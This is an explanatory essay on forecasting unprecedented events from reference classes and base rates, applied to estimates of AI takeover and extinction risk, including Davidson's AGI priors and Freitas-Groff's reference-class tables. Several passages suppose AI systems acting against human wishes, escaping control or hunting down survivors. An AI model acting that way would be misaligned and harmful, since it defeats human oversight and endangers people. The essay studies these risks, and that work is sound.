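# Reference classes for unprecedented events, and the limits of comparing advanced AI with colonial conquest

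## Forecasting from past cases, and the problem of choosing them

Forecasters often estimate how likely something is by counting how often similar things have happened. To estimate the chance that a house will burn down this year, an insurer looks at past fires in houses of the same kind. The set of past cases that the forecaster compares with the new one is the *reference class*, and the share of those cases that had the outcome is the *base rate*. If 3 in 1,000 such houses burned down last year, the insurer starts with an estimate of 0.3%.

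The method is hard to apply to outcomes that have never occurred, such as an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's resources or institutions against human wishes, with or without extinction. People still want to know how likely a takeover is, because companies are trying to build *advanced AI*, meaning systems that match or exceed humans at most cognitive work. Some writers look to history for substitute cases, often choosing encounters between technologically unequal societies, above all the Iberian conquests of the 1500s. It is far from obvious that the fall of the Aztec empire in 1521 should change anyone's estimate of what AI will do, though it is also unclear what else should.

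### The outside view and the inside view

The standard story in favour of counting past cases is one of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's own failures, which he describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from his 2011 book. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

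Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, about other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. Fox's estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, but he now recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

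Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called the team's first method the *inside view*, which forecasts from a model of how the particular case will unfold. The team knew roughly how many chapters remained and how long the first ones had taken, and extrapolated. The *outside view* forecasts from the record of similar cases and sets aside the details of the case at hand. Divorces, illnesses and disputes with the bureaucracy delayed the book, and nobody could have foreseen any particular one of them. The other teams presumably had unforeseen troubles of their own, so the outside view's estimate of seven to ten years already allowed for such delays.

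The outside view can serve as the starting point for a forecast. Kahneman treats the base rate as a baseline, the prediction one would make knowing only a case's category, and then adjusts it for details of the case. For example, someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York City should guess that her height is the average for women there, and raise the guess on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. A baseline like this is a *prior*, the probability that a forecaster assigns before considering evidence specific to the case.

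*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, argues that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. In its account of the textbook project, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, the people in the room had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting. None of them questioned the relevance of Fox's figures, but they stopped talking about them.

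Kahneman admits that one anecdote is weak evidence for a method, and he calls the close match between Fox's range and the eventual eight years "surely a fluke". His general case for the outside view depends on the forecaster having chosen the reference class properly. Fox thought of teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. He could just as well have thought of textbooks by university professors, or of projects for Israeli ministries, and we have no reason to suppose that the figures would have agreed.

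### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century. He pointed out that any person or event has indefinitely many attributes and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. One of his examples is John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. If 98% of men aged thirty live another year, 90% of residents of India do, and 20% of people with his cancer do, all three figures can be correct, but the forecast of Smith's chance of surviving the year depends on which class the forecaster uses.

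The *reference class problem* is that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the data determines which to use. The problem had this name by 1949, when the philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed it in *The Theory of Probability*. Reichenbach thought the answer was obvious. In a passage that the blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces, he considers a man of forty with tuberculosis, asks whether to use the death rate for men of forty or for people with tuberculosis, and recommends "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". On that advice, John Smith's doctor should use the survival rate of thirty-year-old residents of India with cancer, if enough of them have been studied to make that rate reliable.

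The advice is reasonable, since a wide class is full of cases that have little in common with the one at hand. But its two halves conflict. Every attribute the forecaster adds makes the class a better match but also smaller, and a survival rate based on four patients is of very little use. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) illustrate the extreme case with an insurance customer called Alice. Nobody else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her. There are many ways to do this, and the estimated death rate depends on which one the insurer chooses.

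The problem is harder when neither of two classes contains the other. In another of Venn's invented cases, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis of the lungs), and the question is whether John Smith, an English consumptive, should go. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and 50 who belong to both. All 50 could be among the 900 English people whom the island harms, or all 50 could be among the 900 consumptives whom it benefits. The two tables are compatible with either possibility, and we would need a table for English consumptives to decide between them, but none exists. Roth and Tolbert describe the problem more formally as arising when a case belongs to two classes S₁ and S₂, neither inside the other, and the outcome F has a different frequency in each, so that Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂).

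Venn allowed that a doctor forced to choose would use the table for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace has. That choice is sensible, but the reason for it comes from knowing something about how the disease works, which is the inside view, and not from either table. In hard cases, forecasters who take the outside view to avoid arguing about mechanisms still end up arguing about them when they dispute which class to use.

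*A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues, against Reichenbach, that one can often draw a reasonable and informative conclusion in cases like the Madeira one, where there are good statistics for both classes but none for their overlap. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in law, starts from the worry that a litigant can manipulate a statistic by choosing the class. It borrows a remedy from model selection, the part of statistics that deals with choosing among rival models of the same data.

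Roth and Tolbert make the most detailed proposal, which applies to forecasters who make thousands of similar predictions. For example, two models that estimate each patient's chance of returning to hospital might both fit the data on every class of patients that anyone has thought to check, yet often disagree by more than some margin, such as 5 percentage points.

1. Collect the patients on whom the models disagree, and split them into those for whom the first model gives the higher figure and those for whom the second does.
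2. Take the larger group and treat it as a new reference class. The models' average predictions for this group differ by more than 5 points, so the real readmission rate must lie more than 2.5 points away from at least one of them.
3. Correct the model that is wrong. Its average squared error falls. Since that error cannot drop below zero, the process has to end, and it ends with two models that rarely disagree by much.

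Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would bring two fairly good models to within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases. This approach works for hospitals and insurers. But as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge, it can't help with a single prediction, because step 2 requires many cases with observable outcomes. *A Formal Solution* likewise requires good statistics for both classes. A forecaster asking about the first arrival of advanced AI has no such set of cases and no such statistics.

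Treating probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies does little to solve the problem, as the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*. He argued that each of the main accounts of probability either meets its own version of the problem or avoids it by constraining belief so little that it gives no guidance. In his view, part of the difficulty goes away once we accept that all probabilities are conditional. For example, Smith has no single chance of survival, only a chance given that he is thirty, or given that he has cancer. We still have to decide which conditional probability to act on, and Hájek conceded that he had not solved that problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on his paper to make a similar point about judgments of individual cases. It argues that, whatever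 we take probability to be, the difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs.

### Ways of having no precedent

An *unprecedented event* has no past instance of the same kind or scale, though parts of it may have precedents. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, distinguishes such events from wars, famines and pandemics, which can bring down empires but are routine in the sense that they have happened many times. A forecaster's options for an unprecedented event depend on what is new about it.

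Some events are the first of their kind, so forecasters have no base rate to use. De Neufville's example is the first nuclear test, in 1945. The bomb's designers knew that the fireball would heat the air to temperatures never before reached on Earth, and they worried that it might start a runaway reaction in atmospheric nitrogen. They calculated, correctly, that such a reaction would lose too much energy by radiation to sustain itself, but they conceded a "distinct possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way.

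Other events are new only in scale. A war or pandemic that killed most of humanity would belong to a long, well-documented series but would be far deadlier than any earlier case. Forecasters must decide how far to extrapolate from that record. De Neufville, for instance, expects nuclear wars to escalate much as conventional wars do, however much they might differ in other respects.

An event can also be a new combination of familiar parts, and knowing the parts may not show how they will behave together. The designers of the thermonuclear bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 had experience in the field, but the design was new. They assumed in their calculations that only one isotope of lithium, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. Lithium-7 contributed too, the yield was 2.5 times what they expected, and the fallout exposed people in the Marshall Islands to high levels of radiation.

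Some events would leave nobody to record them. If the 1945 nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, no forecaster would be alive to count it as a past case. This is an extreme *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases we know about are not a fair sample of those that occurred. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets that each face a 10% risk of extinction per century, and another 1,000 that each face a 0.1% risk. After ten centuries, about 350 of the first group and 990 of the second survive. Historians on every surviving planet find no past extinctions. More of the safer planets survive, so survival may be some evidence of safety, though philosophers disagree about how much. But a record without extinctions is much weaker evidence of safety than a record without house fires.

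An AI takeover could fall under any of these headings. Someone who sees it as a new combination of familiar things, such as a powerful technology and a struggle for control, can look for records of those things, but someone who thinks it is new in kind will consider those records irrelevant.

### Reference classes and historical analogies

For unprecedented events, de Neufville recommends either projecting a chain of events forward or comparing the event with similar, more routine ones. A pedestrian who sees a car coming uses the first method, predicting what will happen without asking how often cars hit people. He thinks a comparison becomes less useful as the similarity weakens but is still better than none, and that any realistic forecast of this sort should be highly uncertain.

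A reference class contains every case that meets a stated rule, whereas a *historical analogy* is an inference to a new case from one or a few past cases chosen for their likeness to it. If the rule is "first contacts between societies with very different weapons", the forecaster has to count the contacts in which little happened along with the ones that ended in conquest. Somebody who says that humanity facing advanced AI would resemble the Aztecs facing Cortés doesn't have to count the other contacts, and probably thought of that case because it was famous and went badly. An analogy cannot show how often an outcome occurs, but it can suggest a mechanism that nobody had considered, and a single past case is enough to refute the claim that something could never happen.

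The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons held that a person who sees a shark for the first time, with a pilot fish beside it, should give odds of 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. Venn asked which features of that sighting were supposed to recur. Did the pilot fish have to swim in front, and at the same distance? Did the ocean, the season or the species of shark matter? We can't tell from a single case which of its features are essential, and the conquest of Mexico had many more features to consider than the shark sighting.

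People who disagree about advanced AI have taken four broad positions on this problem. Defenders of base rates think a forecaster should start from the record even when the exact event has never happened, using a wider class or a formula made for events not yet observed. Their critics think advanced AI differs so much from everything in the record that no reference class fits it, and that a forecast has to rest on reasoning about the systems themselves. A third group believes the conquests in which small numbers of better-equipped outsiders gained control of large societies are a usable precedent for AI takeover. Sceptics of this comparison argue that encounters between human societies are a poor guide, because the conquests had causes that may have no counterpart in AI and because the famous ones are not a fair sample.

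## The case for base rates when nothing like the event has happened

A forecaster who refuses to use a base rate for AI takeover still needs a probability, or will act as if they had one. People who find takeover unlikely tend to say something like 1%, but few of us have any sense of whether we mean 1% or 0.01%. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff gives this as one reason to look at past cases even for an unprecedented event. The report collects reference classes for the risks of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work). He thinks that even a loosely fitting class gets the forecaster into roughly the right range, and that intuition can then adjust the estimate.

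He also points out that many theories of AI risk are about intelligence in general, and predict that any sufficiently capable agent will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. If that is right, it should hold for clever animals too, which we can check. He also argues that the outside view has a good record on ordinary questions, even though its answers often feel wrong to the people involved. So the feeling that no past case could be relevant to AI is weak evidence that none is.

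That record comes from questions like how long a textbook takes to write, where a decent reference class existed and the answer eventually became known, so it offers less reassurance about an event that has never happened. Still, defenders of base rates only need the rough figure to be better than an unaided guess, and unaided guesses about very small probabilities are poor.

Critics think that advanced AI fits no reference class, or that the two sides will just keep citing rival classes, which forecasters call "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff takes the second complaint seriously but doesn't think it rules out using base rates, because some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing their figures side by side shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

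### Wider classes and chains of events

When a reference class is empty, the simplest solution is to widen it. No AI has taken over a country, but people have produced many inventions that somebody might have feared would end the world, and animal species have often met a more capable newcomer. A forecaster can also keep the type of event but include smaller events. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for instance, assumed that deaths in biological attacks follow a power law, under which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. The record of small attacks then yields a probability for one that kills everybody, if the pattern holds far beyond the largest attack on record.

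Another method is to split the event into steps that do have precedents, which puts numbers on de Neufville's advice to project a chain of events forward. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Several researchers have used this method to estimate the chance that work on dangerous flu strains will start a pandemic. There has been no such pandemic, but there have been laboratory infections and failures of containment. If one laboratory in 500 has an infected worker in a given year, and one such infection in ten spreads outside, the risk is 1 in 5,000 per laboratory per year. (Those two figures are invented.)

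*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 estimates of existential hazards and found that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can go badly wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same simple model of a flu escape as Fouchier did, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Errors multiply along a chain, so if each of four steps is too high by a factor of ten, the product is too high by a factor of 10,000. A chain also covers only one route to the outcome, so it leaves out any route the forecaster didn't think of.

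The early steps of an AI takeover have good precedents. For example, companies have often released products before they understood them. The later steps, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people fail to stop them, have much weaker precedents, and most of the disagreement is about these later steps.

### Estimating from zero occurrences

Estimating an event's frequency as zero because it has never happened is wrong after ten trials and still unsafe after a thousand. The standard alternative is Laplace's rule of succession, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, call the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of inference after Bayes's own. The philosopher Toby Ord presented the rule at a Future of Humanity Institute seminar in Oxford as a simple way to set a prior for unprecedented events.

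Suppose that an event has some fixed but unknown probability p of happening on each trial, and that before the first trial we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n trials without the event, we weight each value of p by how well it would have predicted that record, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. The weighted average of p is then our estimate for the next trial:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

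With s occurrences in n trials, the same reasoning gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the event's frequency after adding two imaginary trials, one in which it happened and one in which it didn't.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1 and less on those in the middle. It is equivalent to adding half an imaginary occurrence and half an imaginary non-occurrence to the data, so the estimate after s occurrences in n trials becomes (s + 0.5)/(n + 1).

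The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the event's probability per trial, p, instead of an estimate. The bound is the value of p at which n trials without the event would have had only a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, we get p ≈ 3/n. If p were higher, the chance of seeing no events in n trials would be below 5%.

| | 0 events in 10 trials | 0 events in 100 trials |
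|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 1/(n + 2) | 8.3% | 0.98% |
| Jeffreys, 0.5/(n + 1) | 4.5% | 0.50% |
| Rule of three, 3/n | 30% (exactly, 26%) | 3.0% |

Laplace's estimate remains about twice the Jeffreys estimate however long the record runs without an event. Both depend on the starting assumption because the record contains no events.

People who use Laplace's rule have criticized its assumptions. The LessWrong post *Limitations of Laplace’s Rule of Succession* notes that the rule gives an event a 50% chance on the first trial, so it typically overstates the chance of anything unprecedented. The rule also treats trials as independent, although technology presumably improves from year to year. Another post, *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession*, objects that a uniform prior gives as much weight to probabilities between 0.3456 and 0.3457 as to those between 0 and 0.0001, although many real processes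 rarely succeed and so belong in the second interval. Laplace used the rule to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 after 5,000 years of sunrises. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* comments that even in his day the hypothesis "the Sun always rises" deserved special weight, which a uniform prior does not give it.

To use Laplace's rule, a forecaster must decide what counts as a trial. After n trials without the event, the rule puts the chance of at least one occurrence in the next m trials at m/(n + m + 1). If researchers produced ten inventions in a century that could have ended civilization, and none did, the estimated chance of disaster in the next decade depends on whether the forecaster counts years or inventions as trials.

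- If a trial is a year, n is 100 and m is 10, and the answer is 9%.
- If a trial is an invention, and we expect five more of them in the decade, the answer is 5/16, or 31%.
- If a trial is a unit of research effort, and effort is growing so fast that the next decade will contain as much of it as the whole past century, the answer is almost 50%.

The same history supports all three figures. When the record is short, even the choice of time unit changes the answer. After one quiet year, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of an event in the second year if we count in years, and nearly 50% if we count in days. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. If the event has never happened in n years of records, the corrected rule puts its chance in the next m years at m/(n + m), whatever the time unit. We still have to choose whether to count years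 or inventions.

### Davidson's forecast for AGI

In March 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy published *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, in which Tom Davidson tried to apply these rules to AI. He asked when AGI would arrive, meaning computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. His priors are "semi-informative" because they leave out most of what we know about AI, including how the systems work.

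Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* describes a model that treats each calendar year as a trial at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. The trials start with the founding of the field, which people usually date to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The forecaster then chooses a first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. Laplace's rule would make this 50%, which is far too high for a research programme that had only just begun.

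Suppose that we choose 1 in 300 instead, perhaps after looking at how often other fields have achieved their most ambitious aims. This replaces Laplace's one imaginary failure with 299. Each year without AGI then adds a real failure. By the end of 2020 there had been 65, so the chance for 2021 was down to 1 in 365, and the chance for the whole period from 2021 to 2036 was about 4%. The choice of starting point matters a great deal:

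| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI, 2021–2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 19.5% |

These calculations use the simplest version of the model. Davidson also tried counting researcher-years and computing power as trials. Both have grown quickly, so the coming years contain far more trials than the same number of past years, which raises the forecast. His central estimate was about 8% for AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

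The report came out twenty months before ChatGPT, and its method gives an odd result when applied to the years since. Suppose that no system had met Davidson's definition of AGI by the end of 2025. In the simple version with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the years from 2021 to 2025 count as five more failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9%. It is hard to believe that the years in which language models became a mass product were evidence against AGI arriving soon, but the model can't count partial progress because each trial can only succeed or fail. Counting computing power instead of years doesn't fix this, since it only divides the same period into more failures.

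One reader of the LessWrong version of the explainer, *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, didn't think it made sense to speak of a first trial with a definite probability, let alone one that affects every later trial, and he called the approach useless. That seems too harsh. A prior of 8% for AGI by 2036 was a reasonable reply both to people who were certain it would arrive by then and to people who ruled it out, but it was only a starting point.

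### What humanity's survival shows

Humanity has never gone extinct, but we could not have observed any other result, so our survival is hard to treat as a long run of trials without the event. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record the "anthropic shadow".

Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of striking our ancestors, and a 90% chance of wiping them out if it did. Out of 1,000 such histories, 500 contain no catastrophe, and 50 contain one that people survived. In the other 450, nobody survives to study what happened. The catastrophe therefore appears in only 50 of the 550 histories that have historians, or about 9%, and historians who estimate the risk from their own past will badly underestimate it.

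Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time humans have survived to bound the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so we can practically rule out a risk that high. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the second bound falls to 1 in 870,000.

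They then asked whether the anthropic shadow distorts the calculation. Perhaps a species takes a very long time to produce anyone who can date fossils, in which case every species that manages it will find a long history behind it. They modelled the arrival of such observers in four ways. In the simplest model, observers arrive by a single chance event, and the bounds never move by more than a factor of two, even if that event normally takes billions of years. This is because when extinction is frequent, the few species that produce observers must have done so early. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, observers would look back on about 1,000 years of history, rather than the 200,000 years we look back on.

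The argument fails if observers cannot appear until a fixed time has passed, say 195,000 years. Every observer would then find at least 195,000 years of survival, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think this is implausible because nearly all biological and cultural change involves some luck, and they seem to be right.

None of this helps much with AI because, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, the bounds cover only dangers that our ancestors also faced. The record for dangers from modern technology is much shorter. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 81 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.7% a year on the risk of extinction from them. A risk that high would make extinction almost certain within a century, yet 81 years of survival is barely enough to rule it out. The anthropic shadow weakens the evidence further.

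### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Freitas-Groff tried to use as many reference classes as he could find. He made two estimates for the first fifty years: the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction, and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. For each class he combined several estimates into two weighted averages, giving more weight to the estimates he found more credible.

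| Class and measure | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | | | |
| Species lost to a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Current AI systems killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
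| Products with serious defects | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| **Control of resources** | | | |
| Share taken by a more capable species | almost 0 to 50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Share held by governments and corporations | 4.7% to 50% | 20% | 29.4% |
| Major inventions that transformed the world | 1.25% to 17.8% | 13.67% | 9.17% |
| Share of the economy that AI could automate | 34.3% to 69.3% | 30.5% | 55.8% |

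He gave the most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, the comparison people make when they say that gorillas now depend on human goodwill. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans reached them, which would suggest a 50% risk if humans were the only case. But other great apes are clever too, and as far as he knows, none of them has driven another species extinct. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how clever an animal has to be to count as a case. He also had to decide whether an AI would do in fifty years what took humans many thousands, and he gave some weight to both possibilities.

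The causes of past extinctions may not apply to AI either. Humans killed off other species by hunting them, clearing their land and bringing in rats and dogs. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all ways of using an environment without regard for its other inhabitants, which is what people fear from AI. But people are building the AI, whereas the species that humans killed off had no influence over what humans became.

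Earlier human species look like a closer match, since they competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same food and land. He told a reader who suggested them that he had found the base rate too unclear to use. Of about 18 species in the genus, he thought perhaps one, the Neanderthals, had died out because of us. That would be a rate of between 5% and 6%, close to his arithmetic mean for species in general. But the best study he had found attributed most of these extinctions to climate change, and some populations counted as extinct had interbred with ours.

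The class of known threats contains asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks and other dangers whose rates have been estimated from data, and those rates are tiny. He includes it because AGI is one more thing that people argue could kill everyone, and killing everyone is hard. He expects the class to give too low a figure for AI because, unlike an asteroid, an agent pursuing a goal can hunt down survivors.

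For inventions he used the Jeffreys prior, and one of his entries is easy to reproduce. He went through a list of historic inventions, picked out those for which he could tell a story ending in extinction, and sorted them into distinct categories. None had caused extinction. His formula is 1/(2 + 2n), which is the same as 0.5/(n + 1), and his result of 5.0% over fifty years implies that n was 9:

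0.5/(9 + 1) = 0.05

He also reports that at any rate above 40.1%, the chance of so many inventions without a disaster would have been less than 1%. Nine trials also give that figure, since 1 − 0.01^(1/9) is 40%. So the 5% follows correctly from nine trials without a disaster. Laplace's rule would have given 1/11, or 9%. When he counted individual inventions instead of categories, the estimate fell to 0.61%, which corresponds to 81 inventions. The eightfold difference comes from how he grouped the same history. He regards these figures as upper bounds because they ignore everything else we know about human survival.

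He had less confidence in the other classes. Governments and corporations are the closest existing examples of agents with more than human abilities, but they consist of people, and humans may give them resources more willingly than they would give them to a machine. For current AI systems, he had at most a few dozen incidents involving deaths, and none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted them. The figures for defective products range from about 2 in 10 billion to the 58.5% of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and a defect such as a faulty seat belt is not much like an AI escaping control.

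The report also contains some small errors. The average for the AI share of the economy, 30.5%, is lower than the lowest estimate in its range, which is impossible. For species extinction, the body of the report gives 8.24% and 0.907%, but the summary gives 6.69% and 0.524%. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final word.

Overall, he gets a prior for human extinction from AGI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For control over resources, he gets 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. The second range includes a future in which AI systems run much of the economy on people's instructions, so it is not a forecast of AI taking control against people's wishes.

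Arithmetic and geometric means can differ greatly. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. A single tiny estimate greatly lowers the geometric mean, and a zero would make it zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced the zeros with the next smallest value. Geometric averaging makes sense for combining several people's noisy estimates of one quantity, but here the uncertainty is about which class is right. If the classes giving 10% and 0.001% are equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is 5%. On that reasoning, the arithmetic mean of 6.69% is the better summary of the species class, though it comes almost wholly from the few highest estimates.

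### Steinhardt's study of catastrophes

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), by the Berkeley machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, uses Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters to estimate how often the worst ones occur. Steinhardt found 17 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of them began after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Above that threshold, disasters that kill ten times the share of the population are about ten times rarer, so he puts the rate for those that kill 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

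The second figure depends heavily on the fitted pattern. Of the 17 events in the table in Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, only the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian killed more than 10%, and both came before 1500. The pattern also can't continue indefinitely. Extending it to disasters that kill everyone, which Steinhardt doesn't do, would give a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year. At that rate, humans would have had practically no chance of lasting 200,000 years. Most of his disasters were famines and epidemics, which early humans faced too, so their survival is evidence against the extrapolation.

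More usefully, he suggests looking at what caused these disasters. None came directly from a new technology, so he thinks that AI being a new technology shouldn't by itself raise our estimate by much. Most of the disasters, like most extinctions of other species, came from very large natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims had not adapted to, or coordinated groups of humans seeking land, resources or power. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers could train them to coordinate in larger groups than humans can. Few other technologies have either property.

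Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% risk that a disaster will kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He bases that addition on his own judgment, not the historical rate. He also wonders whether years are the right unit for measuring how often disasters happen. World GDP has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous nineteen centuries, so if disasters kept pace with growth, they should now be much more frequent, and he doesn't think they are.

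### What a thousandfold spread is good for

The top of Freitas-Groff's range for extinction is about 1,700 times the bottom. The ends of the range depend on choices about which reference classes to use and how to average them, and another author could have made it wider or narrower. The range is therefore not a confidence interval that probably contains the true value.

Even so, it rules out extreme estimates as starting points. Most of his classes don't support a better than even chance of extinction, so someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has to argue for that from claims about the systems themselves. The same is true of someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion. Even the low end, 1 in 10,000, is a hundred times the one-in-a-million cancer risk that US regulators have used as a benchmark for acceptable risk. The class of known threats alone has an arithmetic mean of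 about 1 in 19,000, also well above that benchmark.

These base rates are enough to justify studying the risk and spending money to reduce it. But they don't settle whether a government should stop companies from building AGI, which might be sensible at a risk of 1 in 6 and would be much harder to defend at 1 in 10,000. To choose between those figures, we have to decide whether AI will be more like the arrival of humans among the mammoths or more like a ninth frightening invention that doesn't kill everyone, and the base rates don't help with that.

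## The case that no reference class fits advanced AI

Freitas-Groff's figures for extinction differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Some critics of base rates would say that this is bound to happen when none of the reference classes has much to do with advanced AI. Some of these critics conclude that nobody can put a useful probability on extinction by AI, so governments shouldn't base policy on one. Others conclude that we have to predict what advanced AI would do from how such systems work, and many who try this end up alarmed.

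### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for evidence, but they think people have stopped asking when the subject is AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgment, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

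Inductive forecasts use a reference class of past events, and Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum according to how closely the process behind them resembles the process behind those past events. Coin tosses are at the end where the resemblance is closest. For car accidents, the estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are further along. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, though unprecedented in 2015, could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Extinction by AI is much further along. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as classes for it, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether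 anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

They also call the missing class "a matter of degree, not kind", which concedes more than they seem to notice. If similarity is a matter of degree, a poor match is still weak evidence, which is all that defenders of base rates have claimed.

Deduction starts from a model of how the event would come about. It works for asteroids, with some help from induction. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can extrapolate from how often impacts of different energies occur to estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI will need by assuming that it needs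 about as much as a human brain, but these estimates are far less secure than the physics of asteroids, and they don't help predict whether people would lose control of AGI.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few people changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to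 make its computers run faster and kills everyone by accident.

### Whether a track record could help

We sometimes trust people who can't explain their forecasts because they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record of forecasting elections wouldn't make us believe the same person's forecasts about aliens. They add that even if skill did carry over, we couldn't use the usual forecast scores to identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks.

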